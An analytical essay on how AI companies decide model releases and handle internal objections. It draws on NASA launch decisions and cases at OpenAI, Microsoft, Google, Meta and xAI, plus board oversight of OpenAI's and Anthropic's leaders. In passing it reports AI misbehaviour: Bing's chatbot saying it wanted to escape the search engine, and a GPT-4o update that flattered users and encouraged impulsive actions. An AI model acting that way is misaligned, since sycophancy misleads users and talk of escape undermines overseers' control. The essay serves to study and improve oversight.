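For their report on Starliner, which NASA published in February 2026, investigators interviewed 66 people about the organisation. The Space Review's *We failed them* recounts that some felt NASA had been expected to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have been showing that it was safe. Interviewees also said that technical teams lacked time to analyse the data, and that mission management meetings had no published agenda, so people attended all of them in case one turned out to decide the crew's return. Several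 recalled yelling or other unprofessional behaviour without being asked about it.

Some people, including the technical authorities, felt that managers undervalued or ignored their input. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes the investigators as saying that it took "governance intervention" to get additional data analysis before the final decision. Many people believed that the programme's leaders had made up their minds before hearing everyone, and some stopped speaking up.

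These accounts conflict partly because they concern different meetings. The safety panel watched formal reviews, while the investigators also asked about the weeks of argument before them. Stich gave a third account in The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?*, published soon after the capsule landed. He acknowledged some tension but denied that it had been a yelling and screaming kind of meeting. The investigators' interviews took place months later, and people may have exaggerated the conflict, but exaggeration alone probably doesn't explain so many similar complaints.

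The right to formal dissent did not protect people during those weeks. At a briefing in mid-August, officials explained that nobody had dissented because NASA hadn't yet reached a conclusion. Engineers could appeal a decision, but they had no formal way to challenge the impression that their boss had already made one. The head of safety testing in the imagined company would have the same problem if the chief executive praised the launch plan for eight days and asked for objections on the ninth. It would be more useful to let the head of safety testing order the second pathogen trial on the first day than to allow an appeal on the last.

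NASA also never settled on a default for Starliner's return. Charlie Precourt, a former shuttle commander on the safety panel, distinguishes between working toward proving that the spacecraft was safe for the crew and treating it as "no-go" until engineers knew how to stop the failures from recurring. In Gizmodo's *Safety Panel Calls Out NASA for Downplaying the Boeing Starliner Mess*, he prefers the second approach but says that many people thought they were following the first, and that the ambiguity lasted all summer. Both approaches require evidence of safety, but under the first, people are working toward a return with the crew on board, so anyone with doubts appears to be getting in the way.

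The panel blamed this confusion partly on NASA's failure to declare a mishap while Starliner was in orbit. A declaration would have brought in the agency's safety office and made it clearer who was in charge. In its 2025 report, the panel recommended that NASA require timely declarations. An AI company could similarly let any of several people declare an incident. The declaration would immediately make the model "no-go" and put a named person in charge of deciding what happens next.

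Starliner landed safely without its crew, and officials said that none of the problems on the way down would have prevented Wilmore and Williams from getting home. But another thruster failed during the return, this time on the crew module, and the investigators found that losing its one remaining backup would have killed anyone on board. Stich was right to defend the decision on the grounds that NASA couldn't be confident in the thrusters when it had to choose, even though the safe landing, taken alone, would make the hold look like a mistake.

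The earlier decision to launch Starliner with people on board looks worse. Thrusters had failed on both of its uncrewed test flights, and NASA accepted the risk without establishing whether they would overheat. The panel also couldn't determine how NASA waived a backup requirement for the crew module's thrusters, apparently without the data to justify it. A separate technical authority prevents a bad waiver only if its officers have the evidence and refuse to sign.

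### What transfers to an AI company

NASA has made hundreds of launch decisions, and these three are well known because something went wrong or somebody important objected, so they can't show how often each rule leads to an error. They do show where an objection can fail. At Thiokol, managers reversed an objection before it left the company. During the Starliner debate, some people gave up before a decision was made. O'Connor and Scolese's objection reached the top, where one person had the authority to override it.

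AI developers would find it harder than rocket engineers to write the limits that a countdown poll depends on. Rocket engineers understand much of the physics, and they can fire a thruster on a test stand and count its backups. Even so, after months of tests they couldn't predict how much use Starliner's thrusters could take. AI developers have no comparable theory of which internal faults would make a model dangerous, so a unanimous "go" would be weaker evidence of safety. They could still poll for things they can check, such as whether the monitoring is running.

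NASA is also a public agency. Presidential commissions and advisory panels have examined its failures in detail, which is the only reason outsiders know what Thiokol's managers discussed in that half-hour. An AI company can usually keep such a conversation private. Even as a public agency, NASA has faced commercial pressure. It has admitted that its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts influenced engineering and operational decisions on Starliner. The pressure is likely to be stronger in a company that expects to earn billions from a model. Unlike astronauts, the people whom a released model might harm usually can't consent to the risk.

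A rocket launch happens at a known moment, so everyone knows when the last chance to object is. A model may go first to a few researchers, then to the whole staff, then to some customers, without any step that feels like a launch. The company would have to choose which of those steps need a go/no-go poll. It could also repeat the poll while a hosted model is in use, whereas a rocket can't be called back after liftoff. The closest parallel to that later poll is NASA's debate over whether Starliner's crew should return in it, which took place while the spacecraft was docked and the crew could stay safely on the station. Users of a faulty model would remain exposed to it during such a debate unless the company switched it off first.

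## AI releases that went ahead over an objection or without an approval

A company that requires approval for each step toward a launch has to define which steps count. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft faced this problem with their joint Deployment Safety Board. In October 2023, OpenAI (2023) explained that the board "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". On paper, the board could veto either company's deployments, but it didn't review earlier decisions such as whether to train a model. OpenAI didn't specify the threshold or how many members had to agree, so outsiders can't tell whether a single member could block a release.

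Much of the public information about the safety board comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that went to trial in 2026, in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, testified that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. Even the board's approval may therefore have been fairly weak evidence that a model was safe.

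### The GPT-4 test in India

GPT-4 was the first model that qualified for the board's review. In 2022, months before GPT-4's public release, Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, described the test in a June 2024 New York Times article, republished by the NZ Herald. He had been told that the test used GPT-4 and that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. The board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new version more widely.

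Microsoft's account changed. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, based on "earlier models". When Kokotajlo spoke out, a Microsoft spokesman denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. He added that a predecessor to the safety board had approved the first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023. Microsoft later withdrew the denial and confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4 during small tests, and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

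Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, also testified about the test at the trial. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Campbell thought the model posed little risk but that skipping the review set a bad precedent. The evidence that Microsoft bypassed the board is strong, since Microsoft's admission matches sworn testimony, but the evidence about who knew is weaker. Windows Central, relaying an earlier press report, wrote that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attended a meeting with the company's directors without telling them about the test. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

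Nobody put the test to a vote, so a stricter voting rule would not have helped. OpenAI also shared the weights of its most powerful models with Microsoft, so Microsoft could probably run the test without OpenAI's help. The board had a formal veto, but either company could act alone.

The board might still have stopped the test after learning of it, but the test was already running and would continue unless the board acted. If the companies had agreed that any unapproved test must stop until the board reviewed it, the test would have stopped without any action by the board.

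The board might well have approved such a small test, since the wider release was approved a few months later. But a review could also have assigned someone to read the users' complaints. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the chatbot months before it made headlines in February 2023. That month, the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations. It could have set that limit before the launch if someone had considered the Indian users' complaints when deciding whether to release the chatbot.

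### Who decides whether a model needs approval

According to a March 2025 Wall Street Journal article, Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

A similar question arose in 2023 over GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) describes the testimony of Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared the model to skip the safety board. Asked whether what Altman told her was true, she answered "no". She had checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, whose account didn't match Altman's. Murati said she then made sure the model went through the board.

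According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Murati's testimony is consistent with the claim that Altman made the false statement, but it contradicts the claim that there was no safety review. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert whom Musk's side paid to testify, said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He assumed that Molo's facts were true, so his opinion is not evidence that they were.

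Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the same accusation in a 52-page memo to the independent directors before they briefly removed Altman in November 2023. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, he says that the screenshots in that section of the memo all came from Murati, that he never spoke to Kwon about it, and that he doesn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the board. He says he has since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". A director who read the memo and also talked to Murati might have mistaken one source for two.

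*Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that Musk lost the case in May 2026. The suit was about OpenAI's shift away from its original nonprofit structure, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman said about the safety board. The claim that Altman misdescribed the lawyers' advice rests mainly on the sworn testimony of Murati, who had spoken to both men. The claim that the model received no review at all has much less support.

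If Murati is right, the model was reviewed because one executive double-checked what the chief executive had told her, and the rule did not ensure that anyone would. A threshold based on capability is hard to apply to an updated model, which may be cheaper, slightly more capable, or connected to new tools. If the chief executive can declare that an update falls below the threshold, the board can veto only the models he chooses to send it. OpenAI and Microsoft could have let the board decide what it needed to review, or required the responsible lawyer to sign any exemption.

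### Google's Bard

In 2023, Google's reviewers examined Bard, a chatbot meant to compete with ChatGPT, but had no vote on its release. Google was already under pressure in February, when Bard made a factual error in its own demonstration (Fortune, 2023). In March, two members of Google's responsible innovation team assessed Bard's risks and recommended blocking the release, according to a New York Times investigation published that April. The newspaper's two sources said the team's director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation and played down the risks.

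Gennai told the newspaper that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions in the document and added more risks and harms. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to release it. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She had passed the analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, who decided that a limited experimental launch with safeguards and disclaimers was appropriate. Google released Bard in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

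Gennai didn't deny removing the recommendation, and her explanation implies that it didn't belong in the document. The two accounts differ on whether her other changes made the assessment more accurate or just milder, which outsiders can't settle without both versions of the assessment. The other account came from anonymous sources, but Gennai's on-the-record reply confirms that she edited the assessment.

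Calling Bard an experiment therefore meant that reviewers no longer gave an opinion on whether to launch it. The label had some justification, since Google could withdraw a hosted chatbot and limit who used it. But the people who wanted to launch may also have had an interest in avoiding that opinion by choosing the label. If Google lets reviewers make recommendations only about full products, someone other than the product team should decide what counts as an experiment.

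Majority rule among the senior leaders would probably have produced the same launch. Under a consent rule, the leaders would have had to answer the recommendation to block Bard if the reviewers were members of the group, perhaps by limiting the launch further. If the reviewers weren't members, even requiring unanimity among the leaders might not have helped, because the leaders might never have learned of the recommendation. Google could have fixed this without giving the reviewers a veto, by letting Gennai add her own comments but not remove theirs. At Thiokol, too, managers changed a recommendation before it reached the people who made the final decision.

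It isn't clear that releasing Bard was a mistake. The chatbot gave users false information, as its competitors did, but no known disaster followed. The reviewers may have been right about the risks but recommended too strict a response. The case is better evidence that an objection can be lost before it reaches senior decision-makers than that Google made the wrong decision.

### One week to test GPT-4o

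GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the first big test of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. ETV Bharat reported that the framework's original version, from December 2023, already gave the final decision to the company's leadership, though the board could reverse it.

OpenAI's leaders set the launch date before they had the safety results. A Washington Post article from July 2024, republished by the Sun Journal, reported that the company invited staff to a launch party before testing had begun. Three people familiar with the matter said some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush. The testers completed the catastrophic-risk evaluations in one week, despite complaints from employees. The company also warned the Safety Advisory Group to expect little time to analyse the results.

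A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who gave the company's side anonymously, agreed that the schedule had been "squeezed" but said that a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had rehearsed and had lined up human evaluators in several cities. OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says that more than 100 outside testers had access to various versions of GPT-4o for several months before the launch. This is consistent with the Post's article, because the outside testers had earlier snapshots of the model, while the single week was for evaluations under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

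Both sides therefore agree on the main facts and disagree about whether a week was enough. Passing a rushed test is weaker evidence that a model is safe than passing a full one. Suppose 10% of models are unsafe and every safe model passes. If a full test catches 90% of unsafe models, a model that passes has about a 1.1% chance of being unsafe. If a rushed test catches only 60%, the chance is about 4.3%. If a wrong release is 50 times as bad as a wrong hold, the company should release only when the chance is below about 2%, so it should release a model that passes the full test but not one that has passed only the rushed test.

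In April, the preparedness team and company leaders, including Murati, agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was sensible because advisers could more easily object to the newest model if doing so didn't mean canceling the launch. But the plan protected the company only if the advisers could spot a problem in the time they had. A stronger plan would have had OpenAI launch the earlier model unless the Safety Advisory Group had finished analyzing the new one and found it acceptable.

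A different voting rule might have delayed the launch without changing the final decision. Under a consent rule, a member of the advisory group could have objected that there hadn't been enough time, and the others could have met the objection by adding a week. But many employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and it did. OpenAI later rated it low-risk for biological threats, cyberattacks and autonomy, and medium-risk for persuasion, which was low enough to deploy under its framework. Families have since sued OpenAI, alleging that long conversations with GPT-4o contributed to relatives' suicides. A longer test for catastrophic risks might not have covered that danger.

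The board's power to reverse the decision doesn't seem to have mattered. The directors would have had to act within the same few days as everyone else, and they didn't always hear about launches in time. Toner testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal. At the end of May 2024, shortly after GPT-4o's release, OpenAI announced a board Safety and Security Committee. According to OpenAI (2025), that committee is responsible for overseeing major model releases.

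### The testers who thought something was off

A year later, OpenAI made a more clear-cut mistake with an update to the same model. It rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the company decided to release the update.

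Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated tests on the model, had in-house experts talk to it, and showed it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The automated tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its launch process.

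OpenAI launched the GPT‑4o update despite the testers' unfavourable impressions because the data showed that users had responded well to it. It later described this as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

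The A/B test partly measured what the model had been trained to achieve, so its favourable results were weaker evidence than they looked. During training, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably favoured agreeable answers. The test then counted the same kind of ratings, along with users' preferences between answers and how much they used each version. If users like being flattered, a flattering model will do well on both the reward and the test. Testing more users would only have made the company more confident in the misleading result. The testers' vague unease therefore mattered more than it seemed to, because it was the only evidence that didn't depend on whether users felt pleased.

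Delaying a personality update for a week would also have done OpenAI little harm, while releasing it affected a huge number of people. Even if the company restored the old model, it could not take back advice that someone had already followed, so even a modest chance that the testers were right justified a closer look.

Under majority rule, the result would have depended on who voted. Managers who trusted the numbers would have launched, while a panel of expert testers might have split. Requiring every tester to agree would probably have stopped the update, but it would also have stopped many harmless ones, since people often disagree about a chatbot's tone. A consent rule could have worked better if the group accepted an imprecise objection at first. Someone would then have had to ask the testers what felt wrong and design a test for it, and OpenAI already had researchers studying related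 problems, such as emotional reliance, who could have helped. But if the group had demanded a well-founded counter-argument, "it feels off" would not have counted as an objection and the company would have launched anyway.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to track progress, while the tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. Most importantly, it committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good.

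These changes address the mistake, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an account that makes its own decision look bad. But OpenAI doesn't say in the account who made the decision or whose doubts would be enough to block a future launch. If the same people weighed the same impressions against the same numbers, they could still launch. A firmer rule would let any two expert testers hold an update for a few days while someone investigates their concern. The account is also the company's own, so readers can't tell from it whether any tester objected more strongly than OpenAI reports.

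### Meta's chatbot standards

In the cases so far, somebody had doubts or was left out, but several departments at Meta approved chatbot rules that allowed harmful answers. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out which answers Meta considered acceptable from its AI. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, as had its chief ethicist. The document allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, give false medical information, and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

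The evidence is stronger here than in the Bard case because reporters had the document itself and Meta confirmed that it was genuine. Meta said that the passages about children were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. But the document doesn't show how carefully each department had read those passages, or whether anyone had objected.

All of these departments had approved the document, so requiring unanimity would have changed nothing. In the earlier voting model, if four reviewers each miss 20% of bad passages independently, all four miss the same passage only 0.16% of the time. But lawyers may have checked the document for legal risk and engineers for whether they could implement it, with each group assuming that someone else would judge whether the examples were decent. The countdown poll before the Challenger launch had the same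 weakness. Meta may have needed to make one person, preferably with experience of protecting children, responsible for judging whether the whole document was acceptable.

Later evidence complicates this explanation. In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general had filed in a lawsuit against Meta. According to the filing, safety staff warned in 2024 about romantic chatbots that minors could use, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, favoured looser restrictions than they wanted. Meta accused the state of selecting misleading passages. If the filing is accurate, the departments that approved the standards may have been following a choice Zuckerberg had already made. In that case, letting the child-safety staff veto the standards would have been more useful than requiring approval from another department.

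### Grok's image tools

Even less is known about how xAI, Musk's AI company, decided to release Grok's photo editing. In late December 2025, Musk's social network X began letting users edit other people's photographs with Grok, xAI's model. Many used it to undress women digitally, and it also produced sexualised images of children. On 9 January 2026, X restricted the image tools to paying subscribers, and a few days later it said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Regulators in several countries opened investigations.

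CNN reported that month, citing a person with knowledge of the matter, that Musk had told staff at a meeting before the scandal that he was unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image generator. It also reported that three members of xAI's small safety team had left. The report suggests pressure from Musk, but it doesn't establish who approved the editing tool, whether anyone reviewed it, or whether anyone objected to its launch. xAI's draft safety framework from February 2025 did not name anyone to approve releases.

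If Musk made the decision alone, a safety officer with a veto might have blocked the release. If nobody formally approved the tool, xAI needed an approval step before any voting rule could matter. The danger was easy to foresee because people had used other AI tools to make fake nude images for years. A short test of whether Grok would undress someone in a photograph could have revealed the problem before launch.

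### Four ways for a safeguard to fail

These cases involve four different failures. Microsoft bypassed the approval rule when it ran its test in India. Google's reviewers objected, but their objection didn't count as a vote. In the two GPT-4o cases, OpenAI's leaders overrode concerns about the schedule in 2024 and about the model in 2025. At Meta, all the listed approvers made the wrong decision, though the later filing may show that they also overrode the safety staff.

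| Case | Rule on paper | Failure | Change most likely to matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Joint board approves | Rule bypassed | Unapproved tests stop until the board reviews them |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Joint board approves above a threshold | Attempted bypass, by Murati's account | Board decides what it must review |
| Bard, 2023 | Senior leaders decide after a risk assessment | Objection never counted as a vote | Reviewers' original advice reaches the leaders |
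| GPT-4o, 2024 | Leadership decides on advice; board can reverse | Objection to the schedule overridden | Earlier model is the default until analysis is finished |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Safety tests can block; decision-maker not named | Testers' doubts overridden | A vague doubt triggers a further test |
| Meta's standards, 2025 | Several departments approve | Approvers wrong together | Someone judges the whole document |
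| Grok's image editing, 2025–26 | Not public | Unclear | A named approver and a basic misuse test |

In most of these cases, requiring more or fewer votes from the same decision-makers would have made little difference. A majority of Google's senior leaders, and apparently all of them, would have released Bard. Requiring unanimity instead of a majority would not have stopped a test that Microsoft never submitted for approval, or blocked a document that every department signed. The outcomes depended more on who had a vote, which decisions were put to them, and what information they received.

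The error rates in the earlier voting model apply only if the group reviews every release. A review cannot reduce the risk from models that skip it, however strict its voting rule. If a unanimity rule would let through only 0.03% of the unsafe models reviewed, but 10% of unsafe models skip review, the company releases about 10% of its unsafe models. A majority rule is much more lenient, but would let through only 5.8% if the group reviewed every model.

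### The decisions that never become news

These seven cases are not a fair sample of launch decisions, because reporters and courts look at releases that went wrong or caused a fight inside the company. People outside the company rarely hear about it when a chief executive overrides a mistaken objection and the model works well, or when a reviewer quietly persuades colleagues to delay a dangerous model.

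The publicly known cases could give a very distorted picture of how often leaders are wrong to override an objection. Suppose leaders override 100 objections, of which 90 were mistaken and ten were sound. If the public hears about five of the ten harmful releases but only one of the 90 harmless ones, five of the six known cases will be failures. Readers might conclude that overriding an objection is nearly always wrong, when the leaders were right 90% of the time. Nobody knows the true figures for AI companies, and their leaders' record could be better or worse than this.

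The sample also favours companies whose former employees talk or whose executives have to testify. Four of the seven cases involve OpenAI, partly because of Musk's lawsuit and the company's own published account of the April update. A more secretive company could have made worse decisions without leaving enough evidence to be on the list.

A company could better assess how it handles objections to releases by keeping a log of every serious objection, including those the objector later withdrew. Each entry would record who decided, what they knew and what happened afterward. The log should also cover models the company held back, and note whether later tests showed that the hold was necessary. An outside reviewer could then compare overridden objections with accepted ones, instead of studying only the releases that led to news coverage or court cases.

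## Boards as a check on the chief executive

A chief executive who overrides an objection still answers to the board. Directors rarely vote on individual models, but they can dismiss the person who decides on them. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned to the job five days later.

### Four votes out of six

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI at the time, and its board had six members. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the chair, worked at the company. The other three were Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Under the bylaws, a majority could remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. A majority was four, so without Brockman's vote, removing Altman required all four of the other directors to agree. Three more directors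 had left earlier in 2023. If they had stayed, a majority would have been five, and those four votes would not have been enough.

On 17 November the four directors removed Altman as chief executive and director, and Brockman as chair. Altman learned of it minutes beforehand. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said, without giving examples, that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the board to do its job.

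At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Toner testified that Altman's removal had no single cause and described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). Sutskever confirmed writing in his memo that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying" and set executives against one another. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Altman told the court that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board". A law firm that investigated for the next board concluded in March 2024 that his conduct did not require his removal, but OpenAI never released a written report, so outsiders can't check the firm's reasoning.

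The vote concerned whether the directors could trust what they heard about models, not any particular model. A board that gets false information about which releases have passed a safety review can't oversee releases, whatever its powers. The four votes were also not independent. Toner said the process began when Sutskever confided his concerns, and Sutskever's memo relied in places on material from Murati.

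### How the decision came undone

Brockman resigned within hours, as did three senior researchers. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and a planned sale of employees' shares, which valued the company at $86 billion, was in doubt. The board had made Murati interim chief executive, but she began trying to bring Altman back. On 19 November the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI.

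Microsoft then offered Altman and Brockman a new research team of their own. On 20 November, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. Under the deal that followed, Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat, which he regained four months later. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined.

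The directors had the right to dismiss Altman, and neither Microsoft nor the other investors had a vote on the nonprofit's board. But the decision could hold only if enough employees stayed, and Microsoft's offer made it easy for them to leave together. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have collapsed if she had not acted. In Toner's less flattering account, Murati was waiting to see which side would win and did not realise that her own choice would decide it. If Toner is right, the outcome was less inevitable than the number of signatures suggests, and the directors might have prevailed if they had secured Murati's firm support before voting.

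A stricter voting rule would have kept Altman in his job. A consent rule might have changed more, because the four directors would have had to answer Brockman's objections with specific reasons, which they could then have shown to Shear and the staff. But discussing the plan with Brockman would probably have alerted Altman, who could have organised his supporters before the vote instead of after it. The directors could have kept the plan secret and still written a detailed explanation to publish on the day.

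Employees have far less reason to resign together when a board delays a model than when it dismisses their chief executive, because a delay only postpones a launch. The risk of resignations is greater if the chief executive refuses to comply, since the board's last resort is then dismissal. Both sides would know that when OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most employees threatened to resign and he was reinstated within days.

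### The Safety and Security Committee

The board's right to reverse release decisions dates from the first Preparedness Framework, published a few weeks after Altman's return. In May 2024 the directors set up the Safety and Security Committee, and Altman was one of its first members. He left that September, when the committee became independent of management.

OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named the committee's four members. The chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The others were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Company leaders would brief them on safety tests before major releases. The committee, "along with the full board", could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. OpenAI didn't explain what voting rule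 the four would use, or what would happen if the committee wanted a delay and the full board did not.

The committee gained outside backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after OpenAI made 20 commitments, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The committee, which is part of the nonprofit, can require safety measures, including halting a release.

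O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reported that Kolter would sit only on the nonprofit's board but could attend every meeting of the company's board. Kolter said that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. The agreements did make those powers harder to remove. OpenAI could have abolished the committee in 2024, but doing so now would break a promise to two state officials. The directors who dismissed Altman had no such protection, although an attorney general can't stop employees from resigning.

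It is still unclear what happens to a release if the committee does nothing. Not For Private Gain describes both a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security and a power to halt releases. A two–two split would block a release that needs the committee's approval, but would not stop one that goes ahead unless the committee votes to halt it. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

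### The two formal delays

When O'Brien asked whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential. But in sworn testimony at the trial in May 2026, quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had formally requested a delay twice. Many other times, it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which had made the model late. He said the company had not resisted.

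Kolter's account is good evidence that OpenAI's committee does more than approve what it receives, since he was in a position to know and the company complied. But the public doesn't know which models he meant, how long they were delayed or what worried the committee, so outsiders can't judge whether the delays prevented mistaken releases or were themselves mistakes. The company's compliance also doesn't show what would happen if it refused a request.

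Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that any company claiming somebody can say no should support the claim with a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. Kolter's testimony supplies a number and a stop, but outsiders still lack the dates. Rosenbacke and colleagues also consider the number of stops less informative than the number of decisions that changed after a challenge. By that measure, the committee's requests for more data may matter more than its two formal delays, if the answers ever led OpenAI to change a model or its safeguards.

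### Overlapping boards and missing staff

In September 2026, a report from Not For Private Gain questioned whether the committee could do its job. Lawyers at two advocacy groups that considered the restructuring a major loss for the public wrote the report. They acknowledged the delays but argued that the nonprofit lacked the independence and staff for real oversight.

All of the nonprofit's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. If the nonprofit's directors voted on whether to replace the company's directors for ignoring the committee, nearly all of them would be deciding on their own seats. OpenAI had promised to appoint a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026. It had not done so by September, and the two directors it added in July joined both boards. Those two directors also run companies that are OpenAI customers.

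By the campaign's count, six of the ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, so the four without such ties could not win a vote of the full board on their own. If the committee's membership has not changed since 2024, its only member among the six is D'Angelo, who is counted because Quora is a large customer. The committee's greater independence matters if it can halt a release by itself, but much less if it needs the board's support.

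The committee's members are also part-time, and the campaign found no public sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly for grants and general operations. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the advocacy groups, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's group could hire staff, but he co-signed the critical report a year later.

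Staff matter because a second opinion is useful only if it adds information. In the earlier voting model, a chief executive who is right 80% of the time releases 20% of unsafe models. If a committee with the same accuracy must also approve each release, and judges independently, 4% get through. If the committee relies on the chief executive's evidence half the time, and so makes the same mistakes, 12% get through. If it always relies on that evidence, 20% get through, the same as with no committee.

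OpenAI's side of the argument comes partly from May testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. He described the company as the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety, and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". On this view, the company's own safety teams can supply the expertise, and OpenAI had promised in 2024 that the committee would meet them regularly. This is efficient, since few outsiders know the models as well, but the committee would then depend on people who work for the chief executive for its evidence. O'Brien reported that OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general also gives Kolter access to the information the company's board receives about safety decisions, but this doesn't help if the information never reaches the board.

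OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation into the July 2026 incident. The campaign could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier containment failures. The campaign may also be wrong about the committee's staffing, because OpenAI's support agreement with the nonprofit is not public. OpenAI could settle the staffing question by publishing how many people work for the committee and what they can see.

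### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of Anthropic's board. On almost all other shareholder votes, the seven co-founders, including Amodei, control 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by a company they own. Fortune described this arrangement in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public.

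Each founder has pledged to donate 80% of their equity, but this won't weaken that vote, because the share keeps its 50.1% regardless. The founders' control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. If a delayed model hurts the stock price, public shareholders therefore can't respond by voting in new directors.

The trust can affect a release only through Anthropic's directors. To stop a release that Amodei wanted, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them, and those directors would then have to overrule or dismiss him. This would probably take longer than the days or weeks before a launch. The arrangement is better suited to changing how Anthropic decides than to reversing a particular decision. The Responsible Scaling Officer was much more directly involved in each release, sharing the final decision with the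 chief executive under the 2025 policy.

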